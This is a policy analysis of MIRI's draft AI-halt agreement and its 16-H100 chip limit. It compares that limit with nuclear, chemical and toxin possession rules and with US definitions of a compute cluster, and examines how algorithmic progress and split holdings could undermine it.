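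It also matters whether progress means catching up with existing models or going beyond them. Epoch AI thinks much of the gain comes from better data, including text generated by larger models. DistilBERT, a language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities for about 3 percent of the training computation. This kind of imitation helps a developer match an existing model but not surpass it. Under MIRI's agreement, models from before the halt would stay available, so a violator could catch up with them quickly but would probably be slower to go further.

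The calculation that lowers the limit from 16 chips to 5 also assumes that 16 was only just low enough to begin with. MIRI's cap is about 1/500 of the computation used for Grok 4, and MIRI does not think that frontier models in 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense. If that is right, algorithms would have to become 500 times as efficient before a run at the cap could produce a model equivalent to Grok 4. That would take 5.7 years if efficiency improves 3× a year, 2.7 years at 10×, and 18 months at 60×.

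Some of that margin has already gone, because Scher and colleagues based their judgment on algorithms from mid-2025. By December 2026, sixteen months later, algorithmic progress would have used up a factor of about 4 at a threefold yearly rate, or about 20 at a tenfold rate.

### Whether research restrictions could hold the limit steady

The research restrictions in MIRI's draft would ban or control work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, but allow research on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a later MIRI paper, concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months.

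If a limit on chips also slowed the research, a separate ban might be unnecessary. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides some support for this. It found that important innovations help large training runs much more than small ones, and suggested that limits on computing could slow algorithmic progress substantially. In its experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A violator with a small cluster would benefit less from such discoveries and have more trouble making them. But those experiments were tiny, and applying the trend to 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

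There is more direct evidence that researchers do not need many chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the hardware used for the experiments in each original paper. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. The transformer came from experiments on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

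This probably understates how much a limit would slow research. Barnett counted innovations without weighing how much each one helped, and could not count failed experiments that nobody published. The amount of hardware used to develop new innovations was also more than doubling each year, and on that trend the median would reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028. However, Barnett expects scarce computing would push researchers toward methods that need less of it, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point about a long-term constraint.

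In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as they can on eight H100s, half the number MIRI's limit allows. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the training took 45 minutes in early 2024 and 3 minutes by January 2025. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports a record of 81.2 seconds by May 2026, set by three students for a class at Yale.

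That is a 33-fold improvement in about two years, though most of it came in the first year. Since January 2025, the pace has been about 1.8× a year, which would halve an equivalent chip limit roughly every 14 months. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* cautions that the contest misses effects that appear only at larger scale and that some entries exploit quirks of the benchmark. Some of the gains also come from using the hardware more fully, which the formula would treat as higher utilization. The pace is similar over a longer period. Andrej Karpathy, whose code the contest grew out of, calculated that the cost of matching OpenAI's GPT-2 had fallen about 2.5× a year over seven years, as Willison (2026) reported, though that figure includes the effect of cheaper hardware.

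So MIRI is right that a chip limit would not last long without restrictions on research, but it is much less clear whether the restrictions could be strict enough. By Rahman's figures, software would improve 50 percent a year even with restrictions in place, so the equivalent limit would fall from 16 chips to 8 in less than two years and below one in about seven. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. To keep the equivalent limit above one chip for 20 years, governments would have to hold software progress to about 15 percent a year.

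Scher and colleagues think governments could watch the people involved, since only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute to frontier research. They concede that a small project might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. The three Yale students are a fair example of such a project.

AI systems could make the problem worse. Barnett warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would work far less well once AI can do the research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to the research. By April 2026, four recent contributions to the speedrun had been credited to AI agents, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. MIRI's agreement would leave those agents in use because it would let people keep running existing models.

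### 16 chips or 64

A critic of the draft argues that 16 chips is too low and that about 64 would be safe enough. The critic starts from Grok 4's training run, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and has not caused a catastrophe, and allows for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, which lowers the worrying level to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. For a violator to need 50 years to reach that level, the limit would be about 64 chips by the formula, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization.

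The critic's calculation gives four times as many chips as MIRI's. Its cap is 50 times higher, which raises the number of chips 50-fold, but it allows 25 times as much time, which divides the number by 25. It also uses 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit, which doubles the number. Correcting only the arithmetic format in MIRI's calculation would give 32 chips.

The 50 years is the strangest of these inputs, because nobody would run the same chips for that long. With a more realistic two years and 8-bit arithmetic, the critic's cap would allow 800 chips. The long period is a hidden safety margin that has to cover everything the calculation leaves out, and it doesn't cover algorithmic progress well. A tenfold improvement over 50 years means less than 5 percent a year, but at Rahman's rate for a halt, the same improvement would take under six years.

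The main disagreement is about the cap. Training at 5 × 10^26 FLOP has not led to disaster, but that is only moderately reassuring, because the companies that did it test their models and restrict what users can do with them. A secret developer would have no reason to do either. MIRI adds that developers can no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons. For anyone who accepts MIRI's cap, 64 chips is too many, because they would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months and the post-training limit in 18 days.

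For someone who thinks the dangerous level is well above 10^24, setting the limit at 16 chips instead of 64 mainly delays when better algorithms make an exempt cluster dangerous. The delay is about 15 months if algorithms improve 3× a year, seven months at 10×, and a little over three years at 1.5×. Slowing algorithmic progress from 3× to 1.5× a year would add far more time, because a 500-fold margin would last about 15 years instead of less than six.

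## How possession limits are set for chemicals, nuclear material and toxins

MIRI and its critic both start from an amount of training they consider dangerous and work back to a number of chips. Governments have set limits on nuclear material, industrial chemicals and toxins for decades. They set some of these limits with a calculation much like MIRI's, and others by ranking substances according to how dangerous and how common they are.

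### Working back from one bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, which needs more processing, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA explains in its glossary that these amounts allow for losses in manufacturing and are not critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

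The agency also estimates how long a government would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, plutonium in used reactor fuel 1 to 3 months, and low-enriched uranium 3 to 12 months. Inspectors try to visit often enough to notice a missing significant quantity in time. The two-year period in MIRI's calculation does not correspond to any such schedule.

The US Department of Energy sets its plutonium figure at 4 kilograms, half the IAEA's, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, explains that adopting the lower figure would require inspections about twice as often. The IAEA is chronically short of money, so any change becomes a political fight among its members, and the uranium figures have stayed the same since 1980. A chip authority would probably meet the same resistance,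 because every cut in its limit would add clusters to find and inspect.

The amounts a country may keep outside inspection are usually much smaller than a significant quantity. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the standard inspection agreement, under which a government can ask the IAEA to exempt plutonium and enriched uranium up to a weighted total of one kilogram. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as its weight times its enrichment, and uranium below that level counts as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. The limit allows 1.1 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent enrichment, or 80 kilograms at 5 percent.

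That is an eighth of a significant quantity for plutonium and a twenty-fifth for highly enriched uranium. The exemption for natural uranium is ten metric tons, a whole significant quantity. The larger exemption is reasonable because natural uranium is useless for a bomb without a large enrichment or plutonium program, which inspectors have other ways to find. MIRI's chip limit has no margin of its own like those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and relies on the margin built into the training cap.

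### Capping machines in the Iran deal

An AI chip is more like a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, than like plutonium. Chips and centrifuges both do a certain amount of work per day without being used up, so a small number can do a great deal of work if they run long enough. The closest precedent for a chip limit is therefore the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other governments, which limited Iran's centrifuges.

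The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) contains the full text of the Iran nuclear deal. For ten years, Iran could operate no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, at its Natanz enrichment plant. For 15 years, it could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, measured as the gas that centrifuges process. Iran could keep 1,044 centrifuges at a second site, Fordow, but could not enrich uranium there.

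These limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the deal. Ernest Moniz, then US energy secretary, said it would grow from two or three months to at least a year. The estimates used the IR-1's observed output, which was several times lower than its theoretical capacity. MIRI's calculation makes a similar adjustment by assuming 50 percent utilization.

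The negotiators needed both caps because centrifuges reach weapons grade much sooner from partly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* estimates that 300 kilograms, if Iran enriched it further, would provide about a quarter of the material for one weapon. The association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* attributes the breakout time of more than a year to the two caps together.

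A downloaded model that is already trained is the AI equivalent of partly enriched uranium. Iran had to dilute its excess uranium or sell it abroad, but no government can recall copied model files. A chip limit therefore corresponds to only one of the deal's two caps, and probably the one that is weaker on its own.

The deal also restricted advanced centrifuges. Iran could test only four types with uranium, in small numbers, and the parties had to agree on how to measure the performance of different types. Researchers could design new centrifuges on computers, but for the first ten years they needed a joint commission's approval to build a prototype for mechanical testing. These rules slowed improvement but did not stop it. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) expected the breakout time to shrink as Iran introduced advanced centrifuges, especially when the main limits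 ended after 13 years.

### Declaring small amounts and inspecting larger ones

The Chemical Weapons Convention must account for factories that make dangerous chemicals for lawful reasons. It sorts chemicals into three schedules, based roughly on their commercial use and their relevance to warfare, according to UK government guidance (2016). Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have some commercial uses but could serve as weapons or as ingredients for them.

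The Chemical Weapons Convention, as posted on the Federation of American Scientists site, sets three annual thresholds above which a plant must declare its Schedule 2 chemicals: 1 kilogram for the most dangerous, BZ, which incapacitates people; 100 kilograms for other toxic chemicals, such as the nerve agent amiton; and one metric ton for the rest, which are mostly ingredients for chemical weapons. A plant must declare if it exceeded the threshold in any of the past three years or expects to next year. The convention does not derive these figures from a number of potential victims or weapons.

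International inspections start at ten times these amounts, according to UK government guidance for companies (2025). A chip limit could also have two levels, which would spare small owners the cost of inspections, but MIRI's draft has only one.

Applying the tenfold gap between declaration and inspection thresholds to MIRI's cap would be a mistake if owners had to declare 16 chips but faced inspection only at 160. A cluster just under 160 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days. The declaration threshold would instead have to be below 16, perhaps two or four chips. The draft takes a small step in this direction by asking governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. It does not require buyers to register, because Scher and colleagues expect few unaccounted-for chips once authorities have cataloged the larger clusters.

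Most plants declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention make none of its listed chemicals. Ordinary organic chemical plants must also declare, because they could switch to making weapons. In 2023 they made up 602 of the 680 sites declared in India, according to the country's National Authority for the convention. They are subject to inspection only if they make more than 200 metric tons a year. A chip register would probably be similar, listing a very large amount of equipment that could be misused but almost never is.

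The system also depends on governments reporting on time. The OPCW, the organization that carries out the convention, received declarations from 66 countries with relevant activities by the March 2026 deadline, down from 69 the previous year (OPCW, 2026).

### Limits per researcher and per bottle

US rules let a lead researcher, physician, manufacturer or distributor keep small amounts of dangerous toxins without registering with the government. The limit is 1 milligram for botulinum neurotoxin, 1 gram for ricin and 10 grams for T-2, a poison made by fungi. More potent toxins generally have lower limits. The limits apply to the amount each holder controls at any time, so ten lead researchers in the same building can each keep the full amount. Anyone who passes on an exempt amount must first check and document that the recipient has a legitimate need for it.

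Counting chips per researcher would suit universities, where several research groups may each own a server, but it would be a poor limit because ten colleagues with 16 chips each could connect them in an afternoon. Researchers could also pool their toxins, and the toxin rules effectively accept that risk to keep ordinary research manageable. An agreement that treats a single violation as a possible cause of extinction could not accept the same risk.

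The European Union's rules on explosives precursors, the ingredients of homemade bombs, limit the concentration of a product instead of the amount a person can buy. Members of the public cannot buy hydrogen peroxide above 12 percent or nitric acid above 3 percent without a license. Someone could still buy many bottles of a weaker product, so sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, including purchases of unusual quantities. An equivalent rule for chips would ban selling individuals any processor above a certain speed, but it would do little to stop a buyer from combining slower ones.

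Businesses that need the chemicals for their work are exempt from the limits on the public. Before his 2011 bombing in Oslo, Anders Breivik registered a farming business, which let him order several metric tons of ammonium nitrate fertilizer. Someone trying to evade limits on AI chips could similarly use small companies that have plausible reasons to own chips.

### Adding up split holdings

Splitting a holding into smaller parts is the obvious way around any of these limits, and how well it works depends on which holdings the law counts together.

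| Rule | Limit | Added up for |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA exemption | 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium, weighted; 10 metric tons of natural uranium | The whole country |
| Iran deal | 5,060 working centrifuges and 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas | The whole country |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 metric ton a year before declaration | Each plant site, with national totals reported separately |
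| US toxin rules | 1 mg of botulinum neurotoxin, 1 g of ricin | Each lead researcher, physician or company |
| EU precursor rules | 12 percent hydrogen peroxide, 3 percent nitric acid | Each product |
| MIRI's draft | 16 H100-equivalents | Each cluster |

The IAEA's one-kilogram exemption for plutonium is a national total, so a country cannot exempt more by spreading its plutonium over many laboratories. Exempt material also becomes subject to inspection again if anyone stores or processes it with inspected material. A national limit like this would not work for chips, because lawful owners hold far too many of them.

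The version of the IAEA's Additional Protocol signed by the Holy See has a more useful rule for reporting raw uranium and thorium. A government must report each location with more than ten metric tons of uranium. It must also add up the uranium at locations with between one and ten metric tons, and report the sum if it exceeds ten. Under the protocol that the UK government (2024) published, several exports to one country that are each below ten metric tons likewise count together once their total exceeds ten.

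A chip law could do the same for each owner, ignoring anyone with one chip and adding up an owner's groups of two to 16 chips wherever they are. Someone with ten unconnected groups of 12 would then have 120 chips on record. MIRI's draft would usually count each group separately.

MIRI's draft bans the most obvious tricks. Owners may not rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring, combine small groups into a cluster above the limit, or break up a large cluster to escape the rules. The last ban would mostly affect existing clusters, because a person who bought 12 chips for each of ten sites from the beginning would not have broken up a cluster.

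A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule limits mixed holdings by dividing the quantity of each material by its own limit and adding the fractions. The sum may not exceed one at any location. The limits are 350 grams for uranium-235 and 200 grams each for uranium-233 and plutonium. Someone with half the limit for uranium-235 can therefore have up to a quarter of the limit for each of the other two. Adding up H100-equivalents similarly allows a single limit to cover chips of different makes.

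### How governments have evaded the limits

The IAEA's glossary describes several ways a government can cheat. It can remove a little material at a time until it has a significant quantity, replace missing fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another site during an inspection. Chips would be easy to borrow, though inspectors who recorded serial numbers would notice.

The worst failures involved places that inspectors did not know about. In the early 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered undeclared nuclear material and activities in some countries that had accepted full inspections, including Iraq. Until then it had concentrated on checking whether declared material was where it should be. Afterward it also began looking for material that governments had not declared, and in 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol to get more information and access.

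Under a 1974 arrangement, the IAEA also let a country suspend most reporting and all inspections if the country had less nuclear material than the exempt amounts and none in a nuclear facility. UNIDIR's *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* explains that the IAEA could not verify a country's material or facilities while it qualified. The agency therefore had no good way to find out whether a country really was below the limit.

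According to VCDNP (2022), a research center in Vienna, the IAEA's board concluded in 2005 that the arrangement was too easy to qualify for and suspended too many checks. A revised version restored the initial report on nuclear material and the right to inspect. In 2024, 15 countries still had the original version, and the IAEA could draw no conclusions about any of them. The Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna was still urging the remaining countries to change theirs in June 2026.

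A chip agreement should therefore let inspectors visit people who say they are below the limit. Under MIRI's draft, a party that suspects another can request a challenge inspection, but the Executive Council has to approve it.

The Iran deal broke down publicly. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran exceeded the uranium cap the following year. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* (2026) reported that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent by June 2025. That is more than ten significant quantities, and about 35 times as much uranium-235 as the cap had allowed.

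Inspectors also lost their access because of attempts to punish or stop Iran. Iran suspended an arrangement with the IAEA after UN sanctions returned (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2026). In February 2026 it told the agency that attacks on its territory had made normal inspections "legally untenable" (IAEA, 2026). The agency stopped verification there after February 28 (Institute for Science and International Security, 2026). A cap on capacity gives other governments time to respond when a country breaks out, but it doesn't ensure that they will agree on a response.

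### What is different about chips

Chips last for years, while the chemical thresholds apply to what a plant handles in a year. Someone who bought 15 chips a year would stay under an annual limit of 16 and own 75 after five years. A chip limit therefore has to cover what people hold, as the toxin and nuclear exemptions do. Chips are also easier to count than nuclear material. The IAEA has to estimate how much uranium is stuck in the pipes and filters of a processing plant, and small thefts can go unnoticed within the measurement error. Chips are whole objects with serial numbers, so a missing one can't be mistaken for measurement error.

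Few people outside the nuclear industry have a use for a kilogram of plutonium, so the IAEA can keep its exemption tiny with little disruption. AI chips are more like organic chemical plants, which do mostly harmless work and are too numerous to watch closely. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sets a high threshold for inspecting those plants. MIRI's training cap is too low to allow a similarly high threshold for chips.

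The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also does not change from year to year. Eight kilograms may be the wrong figure, but it is no more wrong now than it was in 1980, whereas a limit of 16 chips would become outdated after a few years of better algorithms. Past limits on exporting fast computers had the same problem. Of the chemical, nuclear and toxin precedents, the Iran deal came closest to dealing with improving technology, by restricting the improvements for a fixed period.

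The hardest difference to deal with is that chips can work together without moving. To combine plutonium from ten laboratories, someone has to carry it, which gives inspectors and border guards a chance to notice, whereas chips at ten sites need only a data connection. MIRI's draft bans this, but an inspector who visited any one of the ten sites would find 16 chips or fewer and see no violation.

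## Writing the legal definition of a cluster

Ten sites with 16 chips each could be ten lawful clusters or one unlawful one, depending on how the law defines a cluster. The definition can depend on whether the chips are in the same place, how fast their links are, whether they work on one task, who owns them, and their total computing speed or memory. Each test covers some harmless arrangements and misses some dangerous ones, and small differences in wording change whether many chips are covered.

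Drafters of a cluster definition can learn from a few existing texts. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, directed the US Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone with a very large cluster. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to carry out this directive and changed the order's definition of a cluster. MIRI's draft agreement has its own definition, with a limit thousands of times lower. In November 2026 the bureau issued a different rule, on foreign companies that use American AI chips remotely. That rule adds up computing capacity across data centers.

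Only the November 2026 rule is law. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists the proposed rule for carrying out that order as neither enacted nor finalized. No government has adopted MIRI's draft. The November 2026 rule took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, and the bureau may revise it after the public comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

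### Joining the tests with "and" or with "or"

The executive order required owners to report a cluster only if it met three conditions. According to Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the machines had to be in a single data center, have 100 Gbit/s networking and be theoretically capable of 10^20 operations per second. An owner could therefore avoid reporting by failing any one of these conditions, for example by dividing the machines between two sites.

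MIRI's definition covers any set of chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents that is physically co-located, has more than 25 Gbit/s of bandwidth between servers, or is networked to perform workloads together. An owner with more than that capacity has to avoid all three conditions to fall outside the definition.

MIRI's draft defines a cluster more broadly than the executive order did, even though its consequences are heavier. Under the order, a company that fell within the definition by accident would have had to file reports. Under MIRI's draft, the same company would have to get its chips into a declared facility and accept inspectors. MIRI accepts more false alarms because it thinks a single missed cluster could be catastrophic, but that makes careful wording matter more in its draft than in the order.

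### Same place

Location is the easiest test to check, because an inspector can count the chips in a building without understanding the cabling or the software. However, a location test doesn't catch a cluster split between two places.

Scher and colleagues do not define "physically co-located", though one of their examples is three eight-chip servers in the same building. A drafter would have to decide whether two buildings on one campus count. Buildings shared by several owners are harder. If three startups each rent space for one eight-chip server in the same commercial data center, none of them holds more than eight chips and the servers are not cabled together. Together they are still 24 co-located chips, and MIRI's definition has no ownership condition to separate them. The draft puts the duty on governments, so each country's own law would have to specify who must act. The data center's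 operator is the obvious choice, since none of the tenants can see how many chips the others have.

Later American drafts dropped the executive order's requirement that a cluster be in a single data center. The 2024 proposal (Federal Register, 2024) has no such requirement. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, also left it out but used the same speed and capacity figures as the order. Harned points out that developers were learning to train models on chips in separate places, which could have let them train frontier models without meeting the order's cluster test.

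### Link speed

A link-speed test checks whether chips could work together efficiently, regardless of what they are currently doing. An inspector can usually read the speed from the label on the networking equipment.

The bureau's proposed rule raised the speed threshold from "over 100 Gbit/s" in the executive order to "greater than 300 Gbit/s" (Mayer Brown, 2024). This made the rule narrower than the order on speed, though it was wider on location. Someone with 100,000 chips in one building on 200 Gbit/s links would have had to report under the order but not under the proposal.

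Even that example assumes a choice about what to measure, which the proposal leaves open. A server with eight 200 Gbit/s ports can send 1,600 Gbit/s in total, which is far above the threshold even though each port is below it.

The proposal covers machines that are "transitively connected", so if A has a fast link to B and B has a fast link to C, all three belong to one cluster even though A and C are not directly linked. Without the word "transitively", an owner could claim that a chain of a thousand servers was 999 separate pairs.

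MIRI's definition instead adds up the bandwidth between distinct servers and compares the sum with 25 Gbit/s. The notes to the draft justify this figure as faster than internet connections outside data centers, which makes sense for one connection but not for a sum. Together, 250 homes with 100 Mbit/s connections have 25 Gbit/s, and three servers in different buildings, each with an ordinary 10 Gbit/s port, have 30 Gbit/s. The sum grows with the number of machines, whereas training efficiency depends more on how fast each server can exchange its updates with the others. MIRI probably meant the speed of the connection between any two servers, and using that would improve the definition.

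### Work on one task

MIRI addresses the slow-link problem with the phrase "networked to perform workloads together." It is the only test in these texts that covers chips working together at any distance and any link speed.

But this test depends on what the owner is doing with the chips, so the same chips can count as a cluster one day and not the next. An inspector would have to look at software or network traffic to tell, and exempt sites would rarely be visited. The test is therefore more useful for punishing known violators than for finding new ones.

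"Workloads" is also broad. Two servers in different cities that answer chatbot questions from one queue are performing a workload together, and so are computers that render frames of the same film. Replacing the phrase with "to train one model" would exclude both, but it would also require the authorities to prove what the chips were computing. A chip limit was attractive because it avoided that difficulty. As a compromise, the law could presume that sites under one operator are training together if they exchange more than a set amount of data, and let the operator show otherwise.

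### Common ownership

An ownership test would add up one company's scattered chips but miss ten friends who own 12 chips each. It would also give owners a reason to set up more companies.

The 2024 proposal shows how easily a rule can leave gaps. It would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that the text doesn't mention subsidiaries. A company would have had to report an overseas cluster held by a foreign branch, but apparently not one held by a foreign subsidiary.

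Splitting ownership can also make it unclear who must report a cluster. The proposal's threshold applies to the cluster, while the duty to report falls on a person who acquires, develops or comes into possession of it. If three affiliated companies each own a third of the machines, none has clearly come into possession of a reportable cluster.

The choice of verb also affects whether existing clusters are covered. The executive order required reports from those who "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster, but the proposed rule changed "possess" to "coming into possession". Read literally, the new wording would not have required notification from a company that already had its cluster and bought nothing more, although the bureau's explanation of the rule treated companies that had already built clusters as covered. In a chip limit, this wording would be a serious mistake, since most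 of the chips that matter when the limit takes effect will already be in someone's possession.

Export law has a more developed method for tracing ownership. A rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued in September 2025 extended restrictions on blacklisted foreign companies to any company they own at least half of, directly or indirectly. Their shares are counted together, so two blacklisted companies with 25 percent each would be enough. The bureau then suspended the rule until November 9, 2026. A chip law could add up shares the same way and treat companies with the same majority owners as one owner. That would cover ordinary subsidiaries, but not 49 percent stakes or shares held on someone else's behalf.

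### Total capacity and total memory

All four texts use a capacity figure, which means little unless the text specifies how to count capacity. The 2024 proposal counts "computational operations" per second without specifying how many bits each number has. Its 10^20 threshold is about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic but about 50,500 in 8-bit arithmetic. Both formats are plausible for AI training, so the number of chips that triggers reporting could differ by a factor of two depending on the format.

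The bureau was more careful about other ways of inflating or deflating the count. It excluded sparsity, which lets chip makers advertise higher speeds by assuming that many of the numbers are zero and can be skipped. It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. MIRI avoids the problem of number length by allowing measurement in Total Processing Performance (TPP), the rating in US export rules that multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is 253,440 TPP.

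MIRI's definition is also too broad as written. It covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, but the three tests of place, bandwidth and joint work apply only to "networked cluster". Read literally, "any set of AI chips" would include any 17 chips, even on different continents with different owners, and the three tests would be pointless. Scher and colleagues clearly do not intend this, because another article lets people keep small stocks of chips as long as they do not combine them. Deleting "set of AI chips or" would fix the problem.

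The same article describes exempt chips as those with a capacity of "less than 16 H100-equivalents", while the definition covers those with more than 16, so a capacity of exactly 16 is in neither group. This is the most common case near the limit, because two standard eight-chip servers add up to 16.

The definition also refers to "effective" capacity but calculates it from the rated speed of each chip. An owner of 20 H100s with poor cooling or slow storage could argue that their effective capacity was only 14. The executive order's phrase, "theoretical maximum", rules out that argument.

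The definition could also set a limit on memory. This would cover clusters of slow chips that can together hold a very large model, but it would miss a long training run on a small model. In the November 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues mention memory and conclude that speed matters more, though MIRI added a memory test to a later version of the definition. The definition works best if it covers any cluster that exceeds either the speed limit or the memory limit.

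### How the November 2026 rule adds up capacity

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American AI chips could rent them in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which concluded that export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud. The bureau reaffirmed this position in 2014. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule as a way to stop foreign data centers from being used to evade chip export controls.

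The rule requires a license to supply advanced AI chips when the supplier knows that a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to certain customers. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100-equivalents. A customer just below that level could reach 10^24 FLOP, the level above which MIRI would ban training, in about 15 days under MIRI's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization. The threshold would be far too high for MIRI's purposes, but parts of the rule's approach to aggregation are worth copying.

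The rule counts only the computing power that a data center provides to the listed customers, so a site with 50,000 chips that rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company is below the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the total covers either one data center or several "linked data centers", meaning facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

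This describes how cloud companies work better than it describes how anyone trains a model. Most large providers routinely balance loads and copy data among their sites, so the rule would probably treat their sites as one. An operator with three separate data centers and no such links could apparently supply 700 H100-equivalents from each, or 2,100 in total, without a license. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to find out whether the bureau might combine them, and to consider separating the computing that serves the listed customers. It also suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds up computing across sites.

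How much computing a data center can rent out also depends on whether several customers share one allowance. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to supplying "companies", while the background section refers to supplying "an entity". If each customer counts separately, a data center could rent 700 H100-equivalents to each of five unrelated Chinese companies, but if they count together, it would be far over the limit. Morrison Foerster's advice to separate the computing for all such customers fits the stricter reading.

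The ultimate-parent test stops a Chinese company from renting chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. It works less well for a company with several Chinese shareholders and no parent. The bureau tries to make up for this by requiring data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries, and by covering both direct and indirect access to the computing.

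The rule also applies after the chips are sold. If a data center later starts serving listed customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license, even if that company had no part in the original purchase. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license. The controls still apply when someone builds the chips into a foreign-made product, however small a part of it they are. These provisions would suit a chip limit, because a group of 16 chips can become part of a larger cluster long after a lawful sale.

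The supplier's knowledge is a weaker element for that purpose, because a seller who honestly doesn't know where the chips will end up has not broken this part of the rule. MIRI's draft makes each government responsible for all clusters in its territory, whether or not anyone knew about them.

Drafters should be wary of borrowing the bureau's vocabulary. Following another executive order, the bureau now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", so a ban on developing super intelligence in the bureau's sense would cover spam filters.

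### Five cases

| Case | Executive Order 14110 | 2024 proposed rule | MIRI's draft | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three eight-chip servers in one building | Too small | Too small | Covered | Too small |
| One firm's chips in four cities | Each site counts alone | One cluster if fast links join the sites | One cluster if fast links join the sites or they work together | Added together if the sites operate as a unified whole |
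| Rented cloud chips | Provider reports | Provider reports | Provider's site is covered above 16 | Counted for customers from listed countries |
| Rendering farm | Covered only at enormous size | Covered only at enormous size | Covered above 16 | Counted for customers from listed countries |
| Volunteer computing network | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, read literally | Probably not covered |

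The three servers are the easiest case, because MIRI lists them as an example. Their 24 chips have less than a two-thousandth of the capacity that the executive order required. An owner who moved one server across the street would have groups of 16 and 8 chips, which would be lawful if the two buildings had only slow links and did unconnected work. The draft's ban on breaking up clusters would take effect only with the agreement, so owners could rearrange their chips during the months of public negotiation. A drafter could close this gap by basing the rule on what owners held on an earlier date, such as the day the negotiations were announced.

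Suppose a company has 30,000 H100s in each of four cities. The total is above 10^20 operations per second by either way of counting, but each site is below it. Under the executive order, the company would have had nothing to report. Under the 2024 proposal, whether it had to report would depend on the links between the cities and on whether "data center networking", which the proposal doesn't define, includes a long-distance fiber line.

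If the company had only 12 chips in each city, MIRI's draft would not regulate it as long as the sites stayed unconnected. But the draft also directs governments not to keep AI chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible. The CTB could demand further consolidation, though it is unclear whether it could do so for groups below the limit. If two of the cities were in different countries and their chips worked together, each government would have only part of a cluster in its territory, and the draft doesn't specify which of them has to act.

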